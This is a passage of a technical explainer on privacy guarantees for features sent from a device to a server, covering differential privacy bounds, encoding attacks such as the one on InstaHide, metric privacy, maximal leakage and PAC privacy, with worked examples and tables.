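Suppose the attacker knows that the input is one of $k$ equally likely candidates, such as photographs of the same car with 1,000 different number plates. After seeing features $z$, the best attacker names the candidate most likely to produce them. Let $m(z)$ be that candidate's probability of producing $z$. Each of the other $k-1$ candidates must produce $z$ with probability at least $e^{-\varepsilon}m(z)$, so

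$$\sum_x p(z\mid x) \ge m(z)\left(1+(k-1)e^{-\varepsilon}\right).$$

Adding this up over all possible $z$ turns the left-hand side into $k$, because each candidate's probabilities sum to 1. The attacker's chance of being right is therefore

$$\frac1k\sum_z m(z) \le \frac{1}{1+(k-1)e^{-\varepsilon}} = \frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+k-1} .$$

| Candidates | $\varepsilon=1$ | $\varepsilon=5$ | $\varepsilon=8$ |
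|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73% | 99.3% | 99.97% |
| 10 | 23% | 94% | 99.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 13% | 75% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 0.015% | 0.3% |

No tighter bound is possible from $\varepsilon$ and $k$ alone, because a device that sends the true candidate with exactly this probability, and otherwise sends one of the others at random, satisfies the definition.

The same $\varepsilon$ can therefore give strong protection or be useless, depending on what the attacker already knows. At $\varepsilon = 5$, an attacker may be able to tell two known photographs apart almost every time, but can pick the right license plate out of 1,000 at most 13% of the time. If the attacker learns enough about the car to narrow the 1,000 plates to ten, the limit rises to 94%.

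The formula also limits the server's accuracy. If the task has ten equally common answers, the server can be right at most 23% of the time at $\varepsilon=1$ and 94% at $\varepsilon=5$. Getting close to these limits would require a device that already has the answer and randomises only that. Adding noise to ordinary features reduces accuracy much more. The standard method adds Laplace noise whose scale is the largest possible total change in the features, divided by $\varepsilon$. For 1,000 features that can each be anywhere between 0 and 1, the scale at $\varepsilon=5$ is 200, so the noise is far larger than the features.

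As with Fisher information, the $\varepsilon$ values of repeated messages add up. Sending ten frames of a still scene, each at $\varepsilon=1$, instead of one raises the limit on an attacker's chance of picking the true input from 1,000 equally likely candidates from 0.3% to 96%.

### Useful encodings can be told apart

Two inputs that need different labels must produce noticeably different features. Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020) proved in *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?* that useful encodings usually also reveal differences between inputs with the same label. They studied publishing encoded examples so that others can train models on them, as NeuraCrypt's designers later proposed for X-rays. In the paper's test, an attacker picks two inputs with the same label, receives an encoding of one, and has to identify which input was encoded.

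Suppose the encodings are good enough to train one classifier that recognises cats and another that recognises indoor scenes. The attacker picks two photographs of cats, one indoors and one outdoors, and the device encodes one of them. The attacker then runs the indoor-scene classifier on the encoding, and the output indicates which photograph it came from. Carlini and colleagues summarise the result on a conference poster, saying that a scheme which "can be used to learn two distinct functions" isn't strongly private.

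More tasks make the attack stronger, even if each classifier is poor. Suppose two photographs differ on 51 yes-or-no questions, and the classifier for each question is right 60% of the time. If the errors are independent, an attacker who picks the photograph that matches most of the classifiers' answers is right about 93% of the time.

An encoding made for one task can be an exception to this argument. For example, a device that sends only the correct label gives perfect accuracy and hides every difference between two cats. Carlini and colleagues show that any private and moderately useful encoding would have to contain an almost perfect classifier. If nobody can tell the encodings of different cats apart, a classifier that works on encodings must be right equally often for every cat. Someone could then encode one photograph many times with fresh randomness, classify each encoding, and take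 the majority answer, which would nearly always be correct. If no classifier can exceed 95% accuracy on a task, private encodings would therefore allow accuracy little better than guessing.

Their theorem about whole datasets is more general but weaker in practice. It covers any encoding of $n$ examples, including a finished model, and gives the attacker an advantage over guessing of about $1/(3n)$. For 10,000 examples, that is 0.003 percentage points.

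None of these theorems rules out an encoding that hides most of the picture. Carlini and colleagues say that doing so would require first choosing a distance, and that the right choice depends on the context. Their attack on InstaHide, a prize-winning encoding scheme, shows the risk of relying on that possibility. InstaHide blends each private image with another private image and several public ones, then randomly flips the signs of pixel values. The attackers took absolute values to undo the flips, trained a network to recognise encodings that shared a source image, grouped those encodings and solved for the originals. They recovered near-copies of all 100 private images from 5,000 encodings, so telling encodings apart was the first step towards reconstruction.

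Hwang and colleagues conclude that designers have to aim for something weaker than indistinguishability, such as preventing near-exact reconstruction. They add that applying differential privacy to features isn't enough to call them safe, because any strong setting makes the features useless. The table supports this for small $\varepsilon$, but $\varepsilon = 5$ can still give real protection against an attacker with a million candidates.

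### Protecting only similar inputs

*Metric differential privacy* relaxes the requirement for inputs that are far apart:

$$\Pr[M(x)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon d(x,x')}\,\Pr[M(x')\in S] ,$$

where $d$ is a distance that the designer chooses. Singh, Vepakomma and colleagues (2023), in *Posthoc privacy guarantees for collaborative inference with modified Propose-Test-Release*, apply a version of this to split inference. They require the original inequality, with a small $\delta$, for every two inputs within a radius $R$ of each other. The server may learn roughly what the picture shows, but can't easily tell it from similar pictures.

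In the earlier image of 100 by 100 pixels, changing the number plate alters at most 100 pixels, each by at most 1, so the Euclidean distance between the two versions is at most 10. A radius of 10 therefore covers every pair of plates on the same car, and the guessing table applies to them with $\delta$ set to zero. The server could still tell the car from a living room, because those two images are much farther apart.

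The noise required grows with the encoder's sensitivity to small changes in its input. If the features change by at most $L$ times the change in the input, Laplace noise of scale $LR/\varepsilon$ is enough for a radius of $R$. Singh and colleagues' printed formula omits $R$, so it gives the stated guarantee only for a radius of up to 1.

Hwang and colleagues point out that computing $L$ for a neural network is NP-hard. Singh and colleagues make the problem manageable by checking only the neighbourhood of the actual input. In their method, the device proposes a value of $L$, tests whether it holds in that neighbourhood, and sends noisy features only if the test passes. The test also needs noise, because a refusal to send features could reveal something about the input.

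The table gives the server's accuracy for their combination of three training methods.

| Images | Guessing | No added noise | $\varepsilon=1$ | $\varepsilon=2$ | $\varepsilon=5$ | $\varepsilon=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 10% | 92.1% | 51.4% | 75.1% | 89.1% | 91.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 10% | 70.6% | 37.1% | 55.4% | 67.8% | 69.5% |
| UTKFace faces | 50.2% | 71.2% | 65.0% | 69.0% | 70.0% | 70.0% |

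At $\varepsilon=5$, accuracy drops only slightly. The check took 2 seconds per digit and 3.5 seconds per face on an ordinary processor, which is far too slow for video. Its running time grows exponentially with the number of values the encoder receives. It also works only for networks that use ReLU activations, and unusual inputs may never pass it.

Singh and colleagues measure distance in an embedding computed by another network, because pixel distance is a poor guide to similarity. Hwang and colleagues object that a distance in such a space often has no clear meaning. If the embedding puts two people's faces far apart, the guarantee doesn't prevent the server from distinguishing them. Singh and colleagues suggest choosing a radius by looking at pictures from the edge of the neighbourhood, which is sensible but relies on someone's visual judgement.

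### The chance of getting close

Balle and colleagues define a guarantee directly in terms of reconstruction. A release is $(\eta,\gamma)$-*reconstruction robust* if no attack achieves reconstruction error $\eta$ or less with probability above $\gamma$. They developed the definition for trained models and an informed adversary, but it also applies to released features.

Let $\kappa$ be the success rate of the best guess made without the features. Local differential privacy lets the evaluator replace the true input's output distribution with that of some fixed input $x_0$, at the cost of a factor $e^{\varepsilon}$. The features then contain no information about the true input, so the attacker can't do better than $\kappa$:

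$$\Pr[D(x,A(z))\le\eta] \le e^{\varepsilon}\kappa .$$

This allows much larger values of $\varepsilon$ if the input is hard to guess. Suppose the attacker knows only that the input lies in a ball of radius 1 in 100 dimensions, with every point equally likely. The chance of guessing it to within a distance of 0.5 is $0.5^{100}$. Even at $\varepsilon=50$, the attacker succeeds less than once in 100 million attempts.

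If the attacker has 1,000 candidates instead, $\varepsilon=50$ gives no protection. Private photographs are usually somewhere in between, and $\kappa$ is hard to estimate for them. *Beyond the Worst Case* (2025) describes what prior knowledge researchers assume the attacker has when they interpret differential privacy. Some assume that every item in a known set is equally likely, while others allow unequal probabilities.

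In Balle and colleagues' experiments on MNIST models, large values of $\varepsilon$ stopped their reconstruction attack with almost no loss of accuracy. They acknowledge that the attack may have failed because it was weak, and offer the bound as another explanation. The result concerns training records, so it doesn't imply that features can be protected with as little loss of accuracy.

Balle and colleagues also prove a partial converse: a release must satisfy differential privacy if it prevents exact reconstruction well enough against every attacker who has narrowed the target to two candidates. Reconstruction robustness is therefore easier to achieve than differential privacy only because the designer rules out attackers who know that much.

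### Stating what the attacker wants

Quantitative information flow, a field of computer security, describes the attacker's aim with a *gain function* $g(w,x)$, the reward for answering $w$ when the truth is $x$. For a seven-character number plate, the gain could be 1 if at least five characters are right and 0 otherwise. With prior probabilities $\pi(x)$, the best expected gain before and after seeing the features is

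$$V = \max_w\sum_x \pi(x)\,g(w,x), \qquad V_z = \sum_z\max_w\sum_x \pi(x)\,p(z\mid x)\,g(w,x) .$$

The leakage is the ratio $V_z/V$. If gains are never negative, replacing $p(z\mid x)$ by its largest value over all inputs gives

$$\frac{V_z}{V} \le \sum_z\max_x p(z\mid x) .$$

The right-hand side, *Bayes' capacity*, depends on neither the prior nor the gain function. An attacker who tries to guess the exact input from equally likely candidates reaches this value. Its logarithm is *maximal leakage*, which Biswas, Dras and colleagues (2025) call Sibson mutual information of order infinity in *Comparing privacy notions for protection against reconstruction attacks in machine learning*.

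A device that sends one of ten labels without noise has a capacity of at most 10. If an attacker has a one-in-a-million chance of guessing enough of the number plate before seeing the label, their chance afterwards is at most one in 100,000. This is a strong guarantee for secrets that are hard to guess, but it doesn't protect those that are easy to guess. An attacker who starts with a 50% chance of guessing whether someone is ill may become certain.

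The capacity can also be enormous for long feature vectors. One feature between 0 and 1, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1, has a capacity of about 5. If the encoder can produce every combination of values, 100 such features have a capacity of about $10^{70}$.

### PAC privacy

*PAC Privacy* (Xiao and Devadas, 2022) defines a privacy guarantee for a particular data distribution. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a term from learning theory.) The designer specifies the distribution, a criterion for a successful attack and a failure rate $\delta$. The guarantee is that no attacker can succeed with probability $1-\delta$, even with unlimited computing power and knowledge of the distribution and the encoder.

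If $s_0$ is the best success rate without the features and $s$ is the rate with them, then

$$s\ln\frac{s}{s_0}+(1-s)\ln\frac{1-s}{1-s_0} \le I(X;M(X)) .$$

With 100 equally likely candidates and a leak of 1 nat, the attacker is right at most 36% of the time. The limit on mutual information applies to any criterion for a successful attack, so one calculation can cover exact recovery, a readable plate or a sensitive attribute. Bourne and Allison's framework also starts from an information budget, but converts that budget into a reconstruction error.

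This method is practical because the designer doesn't have to analyse the network. If the encoder is deterministic, they run it on many sample inputs, measure how the features vary together, and use that to calculate how much Gaussian noise to add. If the covariance matrix of the features has eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, noise with a total variance of $\left(\sum_i\sqrt{\lambda_i}\right)^2$ can keep the leak below half a nat. An attacker choosing among 1,000 candidate inputs would then pick the right one at most about 13% of the time, the same limit as under local differential privacy at $\varepsilon=5$.

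If 1,000 features vary independently and equally, the noise on each has to be about 32 times as large as the feature's own variation. If the features vary in only ten directions, the factor is about 3. Having fewer directions doesn't reduce the noise in the same way under local differential privacy, because the guarantee also has to cover inputs that never occur in practice.

However, the leak is an average, so it can again be small even when a few people are badly exposed. Suppose one patient in 10,000 has a rare disease, and a device sends the full records of those patients and a blank message for everyone else. If each of those records contains 20 bits of information, the average leak is less than 0.01 bits, so the device appears to provide excellent privacy, although local differential privacy would rule it out.

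Xiao and Devadas can account for an attacker with extra knowledge by recalculating the leak and the prior success rate, but the designer must specify what the attacker knows. Hwang and colleagues also note that nobody has evaluated the bound against realistic attacks. A later paper by Xiao, Suh and Devadas, *Formal Privacy Proof of Data Encoding* (2024), returns to Carlini and colleagues' question of whether encoded data can be both private and useful for training. It reports a much better balance between usefulness and protection from reconstruction than earlier methods of calculating privacy gave.

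### Equal parameters, unequal protection

Each definition has its own parameter, so a designer may want to convert them to a common scale. Biswas and colleagues tested whether this works for Gaussian noise, which can change both a vector's length and its direction, and von Mises–Fisher noise, which changes only its direction. Von Mises–Fisher noise satisfies metric privacy for the angle between vectors. The researchers derived the ordinary $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ that it also satisfies, so they could compare both kinds of noise at the same values.

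They added the noise to gradients while training a small network on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, then tried to reconstruct images from the gradients. At equal $\varepsilon$, von Mises–Fisher noise always led to worse reconstructions than Gaussian noise, but also to a less accurate model. At $\varepsilon=0.49$, accuracy on MNIST was 86.6% with Gaussian noise and 33.0% with von Mises–Fisher noise. At $\varepsilon=173$, the attack's MSE was 4.31 with von Mises–Fisher noise and 2.82 with Gaussian noise, which was hardly above the 2.64 for gradients that were clipped but had no noise added.

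Across the two mechanisms, $\varepsilon$ was therefore a poor predictor of reconstruction error. Bayes' capacity was a better one, since similar capacities gave similar errors with either type of noise. Von Mises–Fisher noise protected better partly because it damaged the gradients more, but Biswas and colleagues report that it also protected better when they matched the two mechanisms for accuracy.

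The evidence is fairly narrow because it comes from one attack on gradients, not on released features. That attack was weak even without protection, with an SSIM of 0.23 on MNIST. The researchers also warn that capacity doesn't reliably rank systems for every attack. A mechanism with a lower capacity has a lower worst case, but another mechanism may do better against a particular attacker. They recommend reporting capacity alongside $\varepsilon$, which seems reasonable.

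### Choosing the assumptions instead of the attacker

A simple encoder shows how much the choice of guarantee matters. Suppose a device encodes one of 1,000 equally likely photographs, 100 in each of ten classes, by sending its correct class without noise. An attacker trying to identify the photograph must guess among 100, so the true success rate is 1%.

| Guarantee | Limit on the attacker's success |
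|---|---|
| Local differential privacy | None, because no finite $\varepsilon$ applies |
| Metric differential privacy | None, if similar photographs fall into different classes |
| PAC privacy, from mutual information | 43% |
| Maximal leakage | 1% |

Maximal leakage is exactly right here, and the definitions that require noise give no protection. The order changes for the device that exposes patients with a rare disease, where mutual information is tiny but maximal leakage is large because many different records can appear in the output.

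Like the Fisher-information bounds, these limits hold for every attacker. But an evaluator will still report a misleading figure if they assume 1,000 candidates when the attacker has ten, or use a distance measure that treats two different faces as unrelated pictures. The theorem remains true in both cases, but the figure doesn't measure the risk the owner cares about.

Such mistakes are easier to find and correct than a weak decoder. A critic who thinks ten candidates are more realistic can recalculate the limit in a minute without training anything. Attacks are still useful for checking the implementation. If one succeeds significantly more often than the guarantee allows, the noise code has a bug or one of the assumptions is false.
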